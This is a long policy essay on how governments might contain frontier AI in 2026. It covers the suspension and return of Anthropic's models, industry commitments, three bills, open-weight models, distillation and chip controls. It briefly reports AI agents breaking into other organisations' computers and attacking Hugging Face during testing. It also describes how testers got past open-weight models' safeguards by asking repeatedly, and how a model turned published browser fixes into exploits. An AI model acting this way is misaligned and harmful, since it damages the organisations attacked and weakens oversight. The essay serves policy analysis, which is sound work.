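In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company argued that other models on sale could do what the report described, and that a standard this strict would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models and asked for a law that set clear and fair procedures for doing so. The complaint about procedure is hard to dispute, but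 the claim that the danger was minor is less certain because most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring access to its product.

### How access returned

In a letter of June 26, the Commerce Department first allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", all of them American organisations (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had withdrawn the models 18 days earlier, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

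In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter to block what the report described. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) admits that it interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards
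- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the new safeguards and those in place when the government ordered the withdrawal, and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

There was no agreed standard for how serious a safeguard failure has to be before officials should act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a failure on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could discover it. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued in June about more than each other's judgement. But unless officials helped to write it, they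 would be relying on a scale written by the companies they supervise.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary agreement

The 60-day period set by the June order ended at the start of August. The White House then invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft of the testing framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). It finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September 10, when CBS News reported the delay. The companies had therefore seen a version of the rules that was unavailable to customers, state officials and independent researchers.

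By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, and several AI executives were calling for slower development. At the end of September Trump met the heads of leading companies, and six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give the staff responsible for this enough authority, to admit outside assessors, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

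The agreement had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
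| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies also hire their own auditors, much as steamboat owners could choose their inspectors under the law of 1838. The December commitments do not give auditors the financial stake that boiler insurers had.

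### Whether a release needs consent

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In practice, a company with a model that is very good at hacking would be unwise to release it against the government's wishes.

The strongest evidence of federal control over releases is the June withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and what officials said about ending it. The Commerce Department decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The White House also told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, SiliconANGLE reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise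 the administration's current approach.

The government doesn't need a licensing law to have this influence. A developer that ignores officials can lose its product overnight, so it has a strong reason to consult them before release. Consulting them may not prevent that loss, since the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. There is little sign that developers must consult officials about less capable models, and the June order to Anthropic did not cover its older models.

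Informal consent gives a developer less protection than a licence would. An applicant for a reactor licence can read the safety requirements and contest a refusal. The developer of an AI model faces a classified test, and the 2018 law behind most American export controls exempts those controls from much of the usual court review. Two legal scholars titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The arrangement is also bad for the public, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials have approved a model they should have stopped.

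### Three bills that would put consent into law

By early December members of Congress had proposed three ways to replace this arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

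| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who may block a release | The federal government | The federal government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Takes effect | No date given | No date given | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

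MONITOR is the closest to nuclear licensing because a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model. The other two let the government block a release. This difference would matter most if the regulator had too few staff. Harmless models would then be delayed under MONITOR, while under FRONTIER a dangerous one might reach the market before anyone had examined its test results. FRONTIER also sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to judge those results against.

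SAFE AI would regulate companies' internal work the most. Government evaluators would test a model both before its developer used it internally and before release. An approval requirement that applied only to releases would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

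Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. It is about nine times as long as the period between Mythos Preview's restricted release and Fable 5's public one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. New regulators need time to hire people and write standards. The emergency power would cover part of the gap, but officials would have to use it before the bill's testing system existed.

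All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft that Republican and Democratic negotiators were discussing in September would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for a federal power to block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a decision to block a model in court (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single national rule is easier for companies to follow, but if federal enforcement were weak, states such as California could do nothing about it.

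SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the end of September.

### What the restrictions gained and cost

The restricted release gave defenders nine weeks before a version of the model reached the public, and longer before most people could use its hacking abilities. Companies that controlled their own software and could update it quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox, gained the most, while volunteers gained much less. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. If patching continues at its May to November pace, maintainers will have fixed only about a quarter of the already reported flaws by June 2027.

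The benefit of the export controls is harder to find. They kept Fable 5 from attackers, but they also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, although partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. The main improvement was one new filter, so whether the controls were worthwhile depends on how much danger the filter removed. Suppose the outage cost users $50 million a day, or $900 million over 18 days, and a major attack would do $100 billion of damage. The withdrawal would then have been worth its cost only if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least 0.9 percentage points. If weaker models could already do the same things, as Anthropic says, the reduction must have been far smaller.

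The filters themselves also hindered harmless users. One founder told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. When Anthropic released new models in September, it cut interventions in medical and biology questions by 85 percent, and some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). If the new filters protect as well as the old ones, most of the earlier interruptions in biology were unnecessary. Anthropic might not have known how to avoid them in June, but a researcher who lost access to the best model for three months was still worse off.

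The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, objects that restrictions like these let a few companies and officials make decisions about a widely useful technology. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, some of which compete with firms that had no access. In October it opened a broader programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, but it still judges the applications. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. It would rather see money and attention go to repairing software, and notes that the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. The June order relies on that agency to help hospitals and small banks get better defences.

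Such controls can also serve political ends. The administration had quarrelled publicly with Anthropic over the military use of Claude before it restricted Fable 5, and the Stimson Center argues that the same powers could protect the public or punish a company that refuses to cooperate. There is no public proof that the quarrel influenced the June decision, and the Amazon report is enough to explain it. But officials gave few reasons in their letter explaining the decision, so neither a company in Anthropic's position nor honest officials could easily show whether the decision was fair.

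When the Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5, Glasswing partners outside the United States, including some that run critical infrastructure, had to keep waiting. The Stimson Center expects other governments to notice that Washington can switch off an American model without warning, and it thinks some may choose Chinese models instead.

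## Open-weight models, chips and falling costs

Restricting a model's release works only until someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Mythos 5 from foreigners. Five months after Mythos 5 launched, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute had both models attack three new simulated networks and found that they did about equally well (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

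Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or weights. Restricting a closed model can contain a dangerous capability only until open-weight models have it too.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the simplest estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

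This lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

In October, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

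The two estimates differ partly because they stop counting at different points. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when it was four or five months behind, but Epoch counted up to October. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet out. Even at release, GLM-5.3's lag was about twice Kimi's 64 days, so hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the kind of task. In July, AISI compared an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with older closed models. It matched models released four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the weaker result on the simulated attack could reflect weaker hacking skills or a weaker ability to carry out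 long plans. On the same tests, the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Other estimates of general ability fall in between. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

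All of these estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the capability for months before then.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, because other people have copies on their own machines. According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals with further training.

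Attackers may need only simple techniques to get past a model's safeguards. In simulated tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards this way between 64 and 100 percent of the time. When AISI tested V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

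The same loss of control also protects harmless users. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model does not have to send patients' data to anyone, and no company or government can switch that copy off. Mozilla, which supports open models, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but it would not have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from releasing their stronger models.

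### Distillation and the September advisory

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop competitors from learning from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to imitate them. This takes little computation. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train originally. Training it further on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, 1,500 times less.

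In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' geographic restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortens development and makes it cheaper.

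China's commerce ministry said the accusations were groundless and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, complains that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory names the models and skills that each company allegedly copied, but some details are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out, so the agencies must either mean later versions of DeepSeek's models or have some dates wrong.

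If the accusations are broadly right, distillation can work within weeks. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier model than K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3's weights were due at the end of July, when Fable 5 had been on the market for about a month in total.

The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. With the last measure, some innocent customers would also get worse answers without knowing it.

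Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a restricted release also makes distillation harder. Moonshot could buy access to Fable 5 but could not openly buy access to Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters also sent most cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. This may be one reason open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability.

### What falling prices do to a legal limit

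The cost of using AI at a given level of ability has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

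Prices fall fastest just after a capability first appears, at a rate of about 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. A legal limit based on cost therefore weakens most quickly when the capability is new:

months until the cost drops below the limit = 12 × ln(starting cost ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

Suppose cloud companies must report anyone who spends more than $100,000 on a single AI project, and a new kind of cyberattack requires $1 million of AI use. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, it will drop below the reporting threshold in about 11 months, or in a little over six months if it falls 75-fold a year.

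Roodman and Bye measured the price of running models, which reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. The computation needed to train a model probably falls more slowly. If it halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, a tenfold drop takes about 27 months instead of 11. The training thresholds in European and American law should therefore last longer than a limit on spending.

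### Chips as a chokepoint

Advanced chips are the scarcest input to AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Three companies, two Korean and one American, make almost all of the special memory the chips need. A regulator would therefore have fewer firms to watch than in most industries.

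The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. It persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their machines too, and in December 2024 it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. That summer it allowed sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

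Some chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records successful smuggling. Court cases confirm that smuggling happens on a large scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

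China has far fewer chips than the United States. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72 percent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers still stayed within a few months of the frontier. A follower can distill the leader's models and copy published methods, and it needs less computation the longer it waits. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer who trains six months after the leader needs about 40 percent less.

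### Proposals for watching the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues collect several proposals for keeping track of chips after they leave the factory:

- **Customer checks.** Sellers and cloud companies would have to find out who is buying computing power, as banks do with people who open accounts.
- **Location checks.** A chip would reply to a signed message from a nearby server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 750 km away. That is enough to tell Singapore from China.
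- **Expiring licences.** A chip would stop working after a set amount of computation unless its owner obtained a new code.
- **Fixed groups.** A chip could exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of others, too few to train a frontier model.

The first needs only a law, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in 2025 that would require the second. The last two need changes to the hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that those changes are not ready. Engineers would also have to make the chips hard to tamper with, since the owner keeps them in his own building and has plenty of time to work on them.

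Older chips would lack these features, but their share of computing capacity would shrink quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues and a rule covers every new chip, older chips will provide about 40 percent of all capacity after one year and 16 percent after two. Their owners could still use them, however, and better training methods would let them do more with the same chips.

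### Training a model takes thousands of chips, running one takes a few

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. A government has a fair chance of noticing an operation of that size, at least on its own territory. Smugglers could still supply enough chips. If one buyer collected all 140,000 smuggled chips in the middle estimate, they could do the same training in three weeks.

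Running a finished model is much easier to hide than training one. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit into the memory of 16 H100 chips, or two ordinary servers. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $40 an hour. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

The hardware requirement also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

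Chip controls can slow the arrival of new frontier models and limit how many copies a company or an army runs at once, but they can do very little to stop a criminal from running a single copy. Nuclear controls do not have this weakness, because every new bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium.

### What a few months are worth

Delay has a measurable value when defenders use it to make repairs. Suppose a new model can break into a certain kind of system, and defenders get access to it before attackers do. If the share of systems still unrepaired halves at a steady rate, then

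share still exposed = (1/2)^(lead ÷ halving time)

If the share of systems still exposed halves every two months, a three-month lead leaves 35 percent exposed and a six-month lead leaves 12.5 percent. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that an attack would do $10 billion of damage if no system had been repaired, and that damage falls in proportion to the share still exposed.

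| Time to repair half of what remains | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 6 months | Value of the extra 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35 percent | 12.5 percent | $2.3 billion |
| 6 months | 71 percent | 50 percent | $2.1 billion |
| 24 months | 92 percent | 84 percent | $0.8 billion |

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, released in August, the first comparable model without meaningful safeguards. It scores slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. The partners' lead was four or seven months, depending on which of the two models is counted. If the exposed share halved every two months, 25 percent would remain exposed after four months and 9 percent after seven.

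Volunteers repaired open-source software much more slowly than that. On November 2, two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, 88 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them were not known to be fixed. For this software, having more people to write patches would have helped more than another three months.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to build web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each and within 48 hours. Against the most recent versions, it combined a published flaw with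 one that nobody had reported, which Mozilla has since fixed.

The same method failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 trying. Setting up the Firefox experiment had also cost them more than $100,000, so a real attacker's first success would cost more than $1,000. Both browsers now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public on the first day of that week and an attack takes two days to build, users are exposed for five days. The software's makers can shorten that period, whatever happens to AI models.

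### Where there is nothing to repair

Suppose an open-weight model that helps to make pathogens adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. Delaying its release by three months saves 2,500 expected lives, and six months saves 5,000. But when the delay ends, the yearly risk is as high as it would have been at the start, because nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen that does not exist yet. With software, a delay also reduces the risk that remains, because developers can use the time to patch flaws.

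A delay could reduce the remaining risk in biology if governments used it to build other defences, but these take longer to build than the lags measured so far between closed and open-weight models. The American policy on screening DNA orders takes full effect in October 2027. If a closed model with this ability came out in December 2026 and an open-weight one followed three to seven months later, the open-weight model would arrive by July 2027, before the policy was fully in force. The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was exceptionally fast.

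Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such material, though it could use information included in a prompt. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard remains in every copy of the model. But it helps only if every developer of a leading open-weight model adopts it, and some do not seem to take even simpler precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

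## What decided whether containment worked

The table compares the cases on seven features that might explain why some controls worked and others failed. One is how fully the technology can be inspected. Inspectors can visit every enrichment plant that a country declares, but not every copy of a downloaded AI model.

| | Steam boilers | Nuclear technology | Chemicals | Gene splicing | Encryption | Frontier AI |
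|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | The boiler | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Listed chemicals | Laboratories, later DNA suppliers | None | Chips for training, hardly any for use |
| How many to watch | About 100,000 boilers by 1890 | About 1,300 sites | About 5,500 declared sites | A few laboratories, later thousands | Anyone with a computer | A few developers, then anyone |
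| Can a checker spot the danger? | Yes, by pressure and wear | Mostly, by enrichment | Partly, by quantity and purpose | Roughly, by the source of the DNA | No | Rarely |
| Failures frequent enough to learn from | Yes | Accidents barely, nuclear war no | Accidents yes, attacks rarely | No, but experiments helped | No | Small ones yes, catastrophes no |
| Reversible | Yes | Material yes, knowledge no | Mostly | Not after an escape | No | Only while the developer keeps the weights |
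| Agreement about the danger | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad at first | Some at first, little by the 1990s | Little |
| Burden on ordinary use | Low | High | Low for most firms | Moderate and brief | High | Low, except in June 2026 |
| Result | Fewer explosions | Nine nuclear states, expensive reactors | Declared stockpiles destroyed, hidden ones missed | No known outbreak | Abandoned in 2000 | Undecided |

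### Conditions that went with success

Controls lasted longest where officials had physical objects to inspect, and the number of people they had to watch mattered less. Inspectors coped with 100,000 boilers because the same few checks worked on all of them. The encryption rules would have been hard to enforce against even a few hundred determined programmers.

A heavy burden alone did not end controls either. Nuclear licensing has been expensive for 70 years, but it survives because most people fear what it guards against. The encryption controls also imposed costs on banks and software companies, but few people outside the government worried about what those controls were meant to prevent.

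Several cases don't fit this pattern. When the steamboat law of 1838 passed, explosions were frequent, the public was frightened, and inspectors had a single part to check. Yet the law had no measurable effect, because inspectors weren't required to have expertise and depended on owners' fees. Chlorine has no chokepoint, but countries still destroyed their declared chemical weapons, partly because armies had found them of limited use. Enriched uranium is the best chokepoint in the table, but inspectors lost track of Iran's stock when its government stopped cooperating. The biologists' pause of 1974 held without inspectors or a law.

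### The same technology with a different result

Vermeer provides a check on these conclusions. He rates nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four features: serious risks, dual use, high barriers to entry, and physical assets that someone can control. Nuclear technology has all four, and encryption has only the first two. (He rates genetic engineering as not dual use, based on policy at the time of the Asilomar meeting. The Soviet weapons programme suggests otherwise.)

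The table above omits the internet. Governments could have controlled it through its cables and exchanges, but they left its standards to private bodies because nobody at the start saw a danger to life. Vermeer uses it to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time they can see them, the technology is hard to change.

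Vermeer puts more weight on agreement than on physical assets, and his best evidence is a second episode in genetics. After 2013 biologists had a precise new tool for editing genes, and many called for a halt to its use on human embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Governments already regulated the embryos, laboratories and patients the work needed, and the work broke Chinese rules. Other researchers knew about it but did not stop it. The scientist later received a three-year prison sentence.

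The biologists of 1974 were a small group arguing about safety questions that experiments could settle. By 2018 the field was larger, companies had more money at stake, and much of the argument was about ethics. Vermeer thinks these differences are why the earlier pause held and the later one did not.

Comparing two episodes in the history of one technology is more informative than comparing different technologies, such as boilers and bombs, because fewer things differ. Boiler inspection improved when better inspectors took over, and restraint in genetics and encryption weakened as fewer people agreed it was needed. Physical chokepoints don't explain any of these changes. They seem to make control possible, but whether it works also depends on who does the checking and whether the people being checked accept the reason for it.

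Vermeer suggests the nuclear model for AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. He suggests the genetic engineering model for AI that is just as dangerous but easy to obtain, and warns against copying the encryption controls. An AI capability that is expensive and depends on monitored hardware can now become easy to obtain within months. He also doubts that a moratorium can succeed without agreement about the danger, and notes that many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause ignored it themselves.

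### Why the comparison proves little

The table has only five past cases, but seven features that are either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, so many other explanations would fit the cases equally well. The cases are also famous. Vermeer says he chose his mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and a random sample of dangerous technologies might look quite different.

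Catastrophes were rare in all of these cases, whether or not the controls worked. Suppose a technology has a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and its controls either halve that chance or do nothing. The chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is 88 percent if the controls work and 78 percent if they don't. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the controls work should be only 53 percent confident after those 50 years. Five technologies with the same record would raise this to 65 percent, assuming controls work for all five or for none.

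The table is therefore better at showing what a control needs than at showing how much catastrophe it has prevented.

### The argument for resilience

The best-known argument against containing AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with effects that will take decades to spread. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks what happens if they are wrong and AI starts to build better AI, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60 percent chance that this will happen by 2028.

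Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They accept that attackers do not have to wait for AI to spread through the economy, so its slow adoption is no protection against misuse. Their argument against restricting models has four premises:

1. AI has no lasting chokepoint comparable to enriched uranium.
2. Restricting the best models therefore delays wide access to a capability by a few months at most.
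3. A government that wants a longer delay has to impose ever more intrusive controls.
4. Resilience reduces harm whoever causes it and whichever model they use.

The essay concludes that governments should focus on resilience and keep "extraordinary" measures for cases with an unusually strong justification. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts before the harm has happened, restricts people who would not be responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market a month after the essay appeared did all three, whereas the boiler law of 1852 did none of them.

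### Whether AI has a lasting chokepoint

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner supports the first premise with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI presents a similar problem whenever the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner attack a power grid, because that ability gets cheaper every year.

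But Toner distinguishes reaching a fixed level of ability from reaching the frontier. The frontier keeps advancing, and each advance takes more computing power, so chip controls can still limit who reaches it.

Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about frontier models. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that the leading companies' models will become dangerous long before open-weight ones do. The group wants to regulate those companies and seek treaties between countries, and it denies wanting to ban open-weight models while leaving the companies alone. A chokepoint that works only at the frontier could be enough for that purpose. The first premise is therefore sound for misuse of an existing ability, but much weaker for dangers that appear first in the largest models.

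### What a few months can achieve

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the companies that used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software. Vaccines, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take far longer to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that months are worthless. They say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Toner builds a whole policy on this idea, which she calls an adaptation buffer:

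length of the buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date people can clearly see it coming

Suppose testers predict a capability six months before the first closed model has it, and an open-weight model follows four months after the closed one. Defenders then have ten months to prepare. Delaying the open-weight model by three months would give them thirteen, but so would tests that detect the capability three months earlier. Earlier warning takes nothing away from ordinary users, so better forecasting is usually the less disruptive way to gain time.

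Governments can also waste the time they get. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer period for preparing against that danger had already begun. The American policy on screening DNA orders takes full effect about two and a half years later. A longer buffer would not have helped much while officials had no policy in force.

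### Whether controls keep tightening

If reviews and chip controls fail to stop a capability from spreading, Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to go on to ban open-weight models, require approval for each release, or even limit where AI researchers can travel. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They also point out that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, so governments' new powers could become permanent.

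Their own historical examples only partly support this. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. Rules on gene splicing and encryption loosened too, while nuclear inspections became stricter after Iraq evaded them. In these cases, governments seem to have responded to what they learned about the danger and the cost, as an adaptive speed limit is meant to do.

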